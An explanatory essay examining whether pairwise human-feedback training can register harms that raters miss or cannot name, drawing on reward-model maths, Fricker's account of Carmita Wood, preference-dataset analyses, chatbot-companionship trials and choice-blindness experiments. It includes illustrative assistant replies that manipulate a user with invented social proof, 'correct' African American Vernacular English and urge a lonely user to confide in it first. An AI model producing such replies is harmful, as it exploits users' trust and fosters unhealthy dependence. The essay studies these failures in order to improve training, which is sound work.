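# Whether pairwise human feedback can register harms that raters cannot perceive or name

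## How pairwise comparisons train a model, and what it means to lack a concept for a harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. For the language models behind chat assistants, the usual judgement is a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers first used RLHF on control problems, then on summarising text and following instructions, and it became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method is appealing because it suits goals nobody can write down precisely. It is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

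That second advantage holds only as long as the person can tell the difference. A response can play on someone's fears to push them towards a decision, talk down to their culture, or encourage them to rely on the assistant too much. The person comparing it with another response may not notice, or may feel uneasy but have no word for what is wrong. Whether the model learns anything about such harms depends on what information about them passes through each step between that person's choice and the finished model.

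### From a choice to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer samples two responses to a prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user of the product, says which is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the researchers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training on them. Other set-ups allow ties. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models of an environment from preferences, codes a tie as 0.5 and a preference as 0 or 1. Ties aside, the label is a single bit that records which response the rater preferred but not the reason.

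One of Lambert's examples shows why it matters that a pairwise label omits the rater's reason. A user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply calls the panic normal, suggests a single practice run and advises them to settle on one or two points the audience should remember. A rater who prefers the warmer reply may have liked the sympathy, the more specific advice or just the extra length, and the label is the same in each case. "Chosen" also means only that the rater judged the response better than the one alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

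The second step turns the labels into a reward model, a model that gives any response a single score. Most developers fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among raters. It predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, 88% if A is two points ahead, and 27% if A is one point behind. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

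Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. If 73 of 100 raters pick the first response in a pair, the total penalty is smallest when that response scores about one point higher. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, so it can apply what it learned from these pairs to responses that no rater has read.

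The formula gives each response a single score, which limits what it can represent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on more robust ways of learning from preferences, points out that the formula can represent only transitive preferences, which excludes a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The score also combines a response's warmth, its accuracy and any harm it does, so the reward model receives only the raters' overall judgment, not how they weighed these qualities against each other.

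In the third step, the developer trains the policy, which is the language model that users will talk to. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy's behaviour moves from that of a reference model, usually the policy's starting version. Raters take no part in this step, although many developers collect new comparisons from them between rounds of training. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, but the best known of them, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula.

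Developers now also use AI models to compare responses against written principles, such as those Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, but they still use human choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes human feedback as still central to the training that follows a model's first exposure to large amounts of text. Lambert reports that leading developers treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know how much of the mix it makes up. Company disclosures do not settle the proportion either. The Claude Opus 5 entry in Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could refer to choices by people or by models.

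### Manipulation, cultural disrespect and dependence-building

Manipulation means influencing what someone believes or does by getting around their judgement instead of giving them reasons. Suppose a user is unsure whether to pay for an expensive course, and the assistant replies, "People as serious as you have mostly signed up already, and the ones who wait tend to regret it." If the assistant made that up, the reply works through flattery and fear of missing out, and the user learns nothing about the course. Arguing hard for the course with true facts about it would be persuasion without manipulation.

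Cultural disrespect means treating a group's language, customs or beliefs as mistakes or curiosities because they differ from someone else's standard. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) give the example of language models that "correct" African American Vernacular English into Standard American English, treating the first as broken. They cite earlier work by Blodgett and colleagues for this example; they themselves measured how much of each language is online. In a hypothetical case, a model might write, "I fixed your grammar: 'she be working' should be 'she is working'." In African American Vernacular English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, so the correction changes the meaning as well as the tone. A rater who does not speak this variety may miss the change in meaning and think the model has only tidied the sentence.

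Dependence-building means encouraging a user to rely on the assistant for company, decisions or judgement in ways that crowd out things they would want to keep. For example, a lonely user might write that nobody called all weekend. Response A reads, "I'm so glad you told me. I'm always here, and I understand you better than most people will, so come to me first." Response B reads, "That sounds like a long weekend. Is there someone you'd like to call tonight? I can help you work out what to say." Response A is warmer, and it also builds dependence.

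Sharma and colleagues use a related idea, situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered. By contrast, the researchers describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and tell them when to send them, in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who sent messages drafted this way later regretted it and said that "it wasn't me". Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied. Because transcripts seldom show what users value or what they go on to do, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.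 Still, the regret is a warning that people can recognise a harm weeks after they might have been asked which response they preferred.

### Perceiving a harm and naming it

A rater can fail to identify any of these harms in two ways, which need different remedies. A harm is unperceived if it doesn't affect what the rater notices or feels when choosing. It is unnamed if the rater reacts to something in the response but has no word or concept for it.

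| | Has a word or concept for the harm | Has no word or concept for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceives it in this response** | Can choose against it and say why | Can choose against it but cannot say what is wrong: an unnamed harm |
| **Does not perceive it in this response** | Could explain the harm in general but misses it here: an unperceived harm | Misses it, and could not describe it if someone asked: an unperceived harm |

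A rater in the lower left cell may know all about high-pressure selling and still take the reply about the course at face value, because nothing on the screen shows that the assistant invented the other buyers. This rater needs a way to check the claim. Teaching them the word "manipulation" would not help, since they already know it. A rater in the upper right cell, by contrast, reacts to the harm but cannot name it, so a written comment about the reaction would be vague or blame the wrong thing.

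A rater who perceives a harm may still prefer the response that causes it. For example, they may see that response A builds dependence but choose it because they think a lonely person needs its warmth more than they need to avoid dependence.

### Carmita Wood and the missing word

The best-known discussion of what it means to lack a concept for a harm is in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts the story of Fricker's central example, Carmita Wood, who started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her, for instance by brushing against her breasts as he reached for papers. The stress gave her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer,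 did not get one, and resigned in 1974.

When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left her job. She could say only that her reasons were personal. The Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group, where women compared experiences that they had each thought private. Every member of the group recognised what Wood described. They decided to hold a public meeting about the problem and needed a name for it to advertise the meeting. Someone suggested "sexual harassment".

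Fricker counts this as a hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. The shared stock of concepts lacked what Wood needed to make an important experience understood, partly because women had little say in forming those concepts. Their limited say makes the lack an injustice. A hermeneutical gap is the lack alone, and a group of raters can have one without anyone having excluded them from anything. Nobody had much reason to coin a term for a chat assistant that asks users to confide in it before anyone else until such assistants existed.

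Wood plainly perceived the harm, since she was in pain, tried to move and gave up her wages. But she could not state it in a form that the official would accept. Writers disagree about how far she also lacked the concept herself. Fricker held that Wood could not make full sense of the experience, while Clanchy notes later writers' objection that she must have had some idea of what it was, because she took her story to a feminist group.

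People who lack the concept for a harm may still describe or explain it, but inaccurately. Wood could say she had been made to feel uncomfortable, but phrases like that fitted badly and understated what had happened. In another of Fricker's examples, Wendy Sanford blamed herself for what she was going through until she heard other women talk about postnatal depression. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on advertising, draws a related distinction between audiences whom relevant concepts never reach and audiences who keep meeting a skewed version of them. A rater who dislikes response A and whose only available explanation is "too chatty" is in Sanford's position, on a much smaller scale.

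Wood's situation differs from a rater's in two ways. She lived through the harm for years, while a rater reads two replies to a stranger and suffers nothing from either. Her case shows that a person can feel a harm without being able to name it, but not that raters will feel anything. She was also asked for a reason, and her claim failed because she couldn't give one. A rater is asked to choose. If the official had asked Wood to choose between the same job with the professor and without him, she could have answered at once.

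### The lonely user in numbers

To illustrate the two failures, suppose response A scores 2 for warmth and 1 for dependence-building, while response B scores 1 for warmth and 0 for dependence-building. Let the true value of a response be its warmth minus twice its dependence-building. Then A is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and B is worth 1 − 0 = 1, so B is better by one point. Counting dependence-building double is a value judgement. Anyone who gave it less weight than warmth would rank A first, and by their standard preferring A would not be a mistake.

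If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, a rater who perceives the dependence-building sees A one point behind and picks it 27% of the time. A rater who doesn't perceive it sees only warmth, where A is one point ahead, 2 to 1, and picks A 73% of the time. Even a rater who perceives the harm sometimes picks A because the formula treats choices as noisy. That rater will sometimes be tired, in a hurry, or more moved than usual by the warmth.

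This calculation does not include the rater's vocabulary. If two raters feel the pull of response A equally strongly and mind it equally, both pick A 27% of the time, even if only one of them can call it dependence-building.

A single label gives the developer little evidence of whether the rater saw the harm. Suppose that raters who see the harm and raters who don't are equally common, and that the developer receives one label in favour of A. The chance that it came from a rater who saw the harm is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73), or 27%.

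## Harms that do not differ between the two responses

A rater who sees a harm clearly may still have no way to report it. If both responses encourage dependence equally, the rater must still pick one and will base the choice on something else.

In the lonely-user example, response A scored 2 for warmth and 1 for dependence-building. The developer could also show it next to response C, "I'm always here, so come to me first," which scores 1 on both. With dependence-building still counting double, A is worth 0 and C is worth 1 − 2 = −1. A rater who perceives the harm sees A one point ahead and picks it 73% of the time. A rater who misses the harm compares warmth alone, 2 to 1, and also picks A 73% of the time. So would a rater who weighed dependence-building ten times as heavily as warmth, since 2 − 10 is one more than 1 − 10. The developer could not distinguish these raters by their labels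 on this pair, however many it collected.

### Why a shared harm cancels

Write a response's score as r(x) = w × warmth(x) + d × dependence(x), where w and d are weights that the reward model has to learn from the labels. The difference that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is then:

r(A) − r(C) = w × [warmth(A) − warmth(C)] + d × [dependence(A) − dependence(C)]

When the second bracket is zero, d affects neither the prediction nor the penalty, so training on that pair does not push d up or down. If the bracket is zero in every pair, then d = −2, d = 0 and d = 5 fit the labels equally well. The final value of d depends on the reward model's starting point and on what it learned elsewhere. The same limit applies to real reward models, which have millions or billions of weights instead of two.

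Pairwise labels can register a harm only if it differs between the two responses in a pair, even when it varies across the whole dataset. Suppose every response to a lonely user builds dependence and no response to a cooking question does. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so raters never compare a reply to the lonely user with a recipe, and their labels cannot show that anything is wrong with the reply.

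A shared harm cancels out exactly only if it counts equally against both responses. A rater might find an invitation to confide more troubling in a warm reply than in a curt one, and that difference would then affect the choice. Developers can also collect more than a choice, for instance by letting raters mark both responses as unacceptable. That would register a shared harm the rater perceives, but through the extra question rather than the comparison.

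If a harm appears in a fraction p of a model's responses, and the developer samples both responses in a pair independently, the probability that exactly one contains the harm is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99. Raters therefore get few chances to vote against a harm that appears in nearly every response.

### What seven datasets could measure

Developers can check how the responses in their pairs differ before paying anyone to label them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the paired responses, so raters' choices could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response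 raters chose. If the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values.

Their method first uses a model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's, which removes whatever the two have in common. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network describes each difference with a few features from a fixed set, here about 4 out of 32.

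In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 pairs it has not seen, and the researchers keep the description only if that model's labels correlate with the feature's values. The raters' choices enter only in the third step, where a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

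The researchers applied this to seven datasets. LMArena collects votes from users of a public website, and the Reddit dataset uses votes from Reddit users. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the last dataset is the mixture used for the Tulu 3 models. The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

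| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Will not give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% | 18% |

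Movva and colleagues tested how well such features predict raters' choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features reached 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. A handful of readable features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The reward model was far from perfect, partly because raters' choices are noisy.

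The features also overlapped with the reasons raters gave. In Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices, 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

An expressed preference is only a correlation, so it doesn't show why raters chose as they did. The researchers read the pairs behind the −34% for sustainability and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on those labels could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

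Neither manipulation nor dependence-building is among the features that Movva and colleagues single out. This doesn't prove that the pairs never differed in either one, because a method with 32 features per dataset will miss rare or subtle differences.

When a harm differs between the two responses, a developer can sometimes repair the labels afterwards. LMArena's users tended to vote for responses that complied with toxic requests over responses that refused them. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The model's accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not change significantly. This repair worked because one response in each pair refused the request. If both had complied, the reversed label would still have favored a harmful answer.

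### Why PRISM and Community Alignment measure different things

Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to begin conversations guided by their values, but Movva and colleagues found quite different features in the two datasets. PRISM's pairs vary in style, tone and whether the model engages, for example whether it discusses abortion substantively or declines to. Community Alignment's pairs vary in content, such as whether a response brings up social justice or gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset. A PRISM rater with strong views about social justice could therefore seldom express them by choosing between two responses.

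The likely reason is how the responses were made. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models at a high temperature, which makes word choices more random. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write several responses with "diverse values".

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain why they abandoned independent sampling. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to differ in values. The values varied along two dimensions, one from secular to traditional and the other from self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy, to survival, which stresses economic and physical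 security.

People within every country varied widely in what they preferred, but the English responses of the 21 models tested fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preference scores. Sets of four responses from the same model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one that leaned towards survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random words do not necessarily express different values.

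One example is close to a case of cultural disrespect. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, a religious rater can pick the kindest but cannot use that choice to show that all of them left out what mattered most.

Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing the cancellation argument directly. They replaced PRISM's raters with an AI judge instructed to prefer whichever response better fitted a given value, such as tradition. The judge usually detected the value when it was present, agreeing with hand labels on 85.8% of comparisons for the secular-traditional dimension and 78.3% for the other.

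The researchers then trained models on the judge's choices and measured how often the trained models' responses beat the original model's by the same standard. Models trained on choices between independently sampled responses won about half the time, as if they had learned almost nothing about the target value. This was true even when the training data used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models. When one model wrote four deliberately different responses to each of the same prompts, win rates rose to around 70–90%. The judge was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the responses it chose between.

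Their instruction for producing varied responses was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, although it named neither. A developer can therefore get more differences into the data without listing them all. But the instruction did direct the model towards values. A developer who wants pairs that differ in how much they encourage dependence would probably have to ask for that, or for something near it, and is unlikely to do so without the concept. Varied sampling thus moves part of the task of recognising a harm from the rater to whoever designs the pairs.

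### Harms that take weeks to appear

Some harms would not appear even in a well-designed pair of responses. Nobody becomes dependent on an assistant by reading one reply, for example. If a developer puts an intimate reply next to a reserved one, a rater can see the difference in style but has to guess whether the intimate style would lead to dependence after many conversations. Trials lasting several weeks give some idea of how hard that guess is.

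In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour such as simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in a closer bond. They changed the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults one version and one topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. These participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

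After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the others. Averaged over the month, the two were about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29).

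Attachment moved the other way, with people who used relationship-seeking versions reporting 6 points more separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended. This distress rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

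The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. For people who also discuss emotional topics, they estimate one more for every 11.

The trial found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The evidence of harm is therefore limited to growing attachment without a matching benefit, in a general population over one month.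 It doesn't show that the attachment damaged people's health, and it cannot rule out larger effects on vulnerable users.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run. Their participants each rated one version and never compared two, so applying this finding to pairwise data is an inference. It is a reasonable one because a rater who reads a single exchange sees relationship-seeking when it is most appealing and before the attachment has formed.

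The causes of dependence remain uncertain after another large trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

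People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Because they chose how much to use it, the trial cannot show whether heavier use caused those outcomes. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, and people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports the same trial alongside a study of ordinary use. The researchers ran an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement and surveyed more than 4,000 users. According to heise's news report *OpenAI study*, they also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, and heavier use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence in both the trial and the platform study. A small number of users accounted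 for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Most raters will not be among those users and may never have felt the attachment they would need to anticipate.

The trials contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Fang and colleagues varied voice and topic, while Kirk and colleagues varied how hard the model tried to form a bond, and neither found that the version people were assigned changed their loneliness. Only Kirk and colleagues found an effect on attachment. If researchers with a thousand participants and four weeks of data can fail to find which features of a chatbot lead to dependence, a rater with two replies and a few minutes has little chance of working it out.

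### Rating a response after its consequences

One remedy is to ask raters for their judgement later, when they know what happened next. A rater who believed the reply about the expensive course would recognise the manipulation after learning that the user had paid for the course, found it unsuitable and discovered that the other buyers were invented.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, gives evaluators a simulated account of what happened after the user acted on the model's advice, and trains the model on their judgements of the advice and outcome together. In three tasks where an AI acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people, models trained this way left users better off than models trained on immediate feedback, while user satisfaction stayed high.

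This approach suits advice about a purchase because the consequences come soon and follow from facts the simulation can include, such as what the course teaches. Dependence is harder to simulate because the simulator would have to predict whether a particular user would come to rely on the assistant after many conversations. Kirk and colleagues needed more than 37,000 ratings to estimate even the average effects of five versions of one model. A simulator that does not represent dependence will describe a pleasant month, and the rater will choose the warmer reply more confidently than without the simulation. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage processes that unfold over a long period.

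Raters would also struggle to connect a single reply to a result that many replies produced. A rater who learns that a user became dependent after 50 conversations may still not know whether response A on the first evening contributed. Comparing two models over a month each, much as the trials did, would avoid this problem, but it would yield one judgement instead of the thousands that ordinary rating yields.

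Real hindsight has another weakness for this kind of harm, because a person who has grown attached to an assistant may rate it highly as a result. The Claude users who regretted messages it had written for them, by contrast, might have rated it lower later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded, but participants still rated them 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session. Asking the same question a month later would have weakened the preference for those versions without reversing it. Detecting the attachment required asking about it, as the researchers did.

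Judging the responses in hindsight also fails to register a harm they share. If responses A and C would leave the user equally dependent, an accurate simulation would show the same outcome for each, and the rater would still choose based on warmth.

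## Choosing against a harm without being able to name it

When only one of two responses contains a harm, a rater can vote against it without saying why. A rater who feels uneasy reading "come to me first" only has to pick the other reply. The unease can be vague, as it was for the testers who thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off before OpenAI released it in 2025.

The later steps of training don't require a name for the harm either. If enough raters reject replies that ask users to confide in the assistant before anyone else, the reward model will give such wording lower scores, even if nobody at the developer has a term for it. Each rater's reaction can be faint, because the reward model learns from thousands of choices together. Raters' explanations can't replace those choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, only 60.4% of explanations matched a feature that Movva and colleagues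 had found in the pair of replies.

This is the best case for pairwise feedback, and a good reason for developers to collect choices as well as written complaints. But it assumes that people's choices respond to things they cannot report, and that they do so consistently enough to detect among the other influences on those choices.

### Choices and the reasons people give for them

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that choices respond to things people cannot report. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

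In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the rate of expected answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother uses it.

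Both effects appeared in people's choices but not in their explanations, which partly supports the case for pairwise feedback. In the stocking study, however, the choices reflected the stockings' position, which has nothing to do with their quality. An influence that raters cannot report may be a sound reaction to a harm, or it may be as irrelevant as position, and the developer cannot tell which from the labels alone.

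A third study is closer to what happens with chat assistants. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made those traits irritating. Similarly, a reply's warmth might lead a rater to think its advice is better, and the rater might then sincerely give the advice as the reason for preferring it.

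Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to them.

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In five studies with 1,144 people, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had expected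 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw the same choices judged the weights less accurately than the participants did, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy.

People often know what drove their choices, at least when someone has already listed the possibilities. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues had to say how much kitchen quality mattered, but they did not have to think of that attribute themselves. The researchers suggest that people may be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly. An unnamed harm is an extreme case of this, so the results apply best to raters who already have the concept.

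Asking for reasons may also change the choice. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. The researchers proposed that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words, then bring their preferences into line with them. A rater who feels uneasy about response A, but can only think to write that it is "more detailed", might talk themselves into choosing it.

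Expert opinion is a debatable standard for judging which jam a student should like, and the experiment did not involve harms. Writing a reason could just as well slow a rater down enough to notice something they had skimmed over. A developer who wants both the immediate reaction and the explanation can record the choice, lock it, and then ask for the reason.

### Whether a missing word dulls perception

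Raters can vote against a harm they have no word for only if they can notice it without the word. The closest experiments on this question concern colour. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and its speakers have to choose between them where English speakers can say "blue". Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) found in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when one was *goluboy* and the other *siniy*. English speakers showed no such advantage.

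The Russian speakers lost their advantage when they had to do a verbal task at the same time, but kept it during a spatial one. This suggests that the words help people while they are making the comparison. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language*, a review of such studies, describes the other possibility, that years of using the words have permanently sharpened perception. If words help only while people are actively using them, teaching raters the term "dependence-building" may do little good when they are busy and not thinking about it.

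The Russian result is disputed, however. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) used the same tasks with Russian and English speakers and did not reproduce the advantage at the border between the two blues.

Other experiments have tested memory for colours, using a task closer to pairwise comparison. Participants briefly see a colour, then shortly afterwards see it beside a different one and say which was the original. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, people generally do better when their language has different names for the two colours. English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue, while speakers of Berinmo, which divides colours differently, do better when the two colours fall on either side of a Berinmo border. A rater comparing two long replies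 also relies on memory, since the first is no longer fresh when they finish the second. Having a word for what was wrong with the first may therefore matter more than the studies of speed suggest.

People who lack the word can still see the difference, as English speakers in Winawer's study did when they told the two blues apart. Raters who lack a word for a harm would probably react to it more slowly or less reliably. But this is a large inference from colours to harms, because both blues are fully visible on the screen, while the manipulation in the reply about the expensive course is not.

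### What raters noticed when their choices were swapped

An experiment on raters provides a more direct challenge. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each of them read 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF side by side and pick the better response in each pair. On ten of the trials, the next page presented a response as the one they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

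Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
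|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had picked | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had originally picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too general to trace, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed them the answer they had rejected, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate".

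Participants who failed to notice a swap may still have had a real preference when they first chose. They saw both responses when choosing, but then had to recognise the substitution with only one response on the screen and no A or B label. That tests whether they remember the wording of a text they care little about. Someone could react clearly to a reply, choose based on that reaction, and forget the reply within seconds.

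Some of the justifications suggest that this happened. In 111 of the undetected swaps, the justification clearly described one of the two responses. In 69 of those (62%), it described the response the participant had actually chosen, even though the other was on the screen. The exact share is uncertain because AI models did most of the sorting. Nine participants who never objected to a swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire, so some people noticed more than they reported at the time.

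Wu's experiments with AI judges suggest the same thing. Fifteen models picked the better of two responses, and Wu then calmly told them they had picked the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its own reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice. Removing the written reasons made it far worse at noticing the substitution, but that doesn't mean its choices had become meaningless. Only four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often without their reasons, and six noticed nearly every false claim either way.

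Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but stay silent still produce a corrupted label. That would be a problem on a platform that swapped responses before recording the choice. Ordinary platforms record the choice when the rater clicks, so what the rater believes afterward cannot change that label, though it could change later ones. In earlier studies of choice blindness, people who had accepted a swapped face or a reversed political opinion carried the new preference into later choices.

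The swaps cast more doubt on the value of explanations. In 42 of 200 cases, people fluently defended a response they had just rejected. A developer who reads raters' comments to find unnamed harms should expect many reasons that the raters made up after choosing.

Wu did not show participants the same pairs again, so we don't know whether their choices were stable. Wu lists this test as future work. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that single labels are weak evidence.

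### Ratings that may not be preferences

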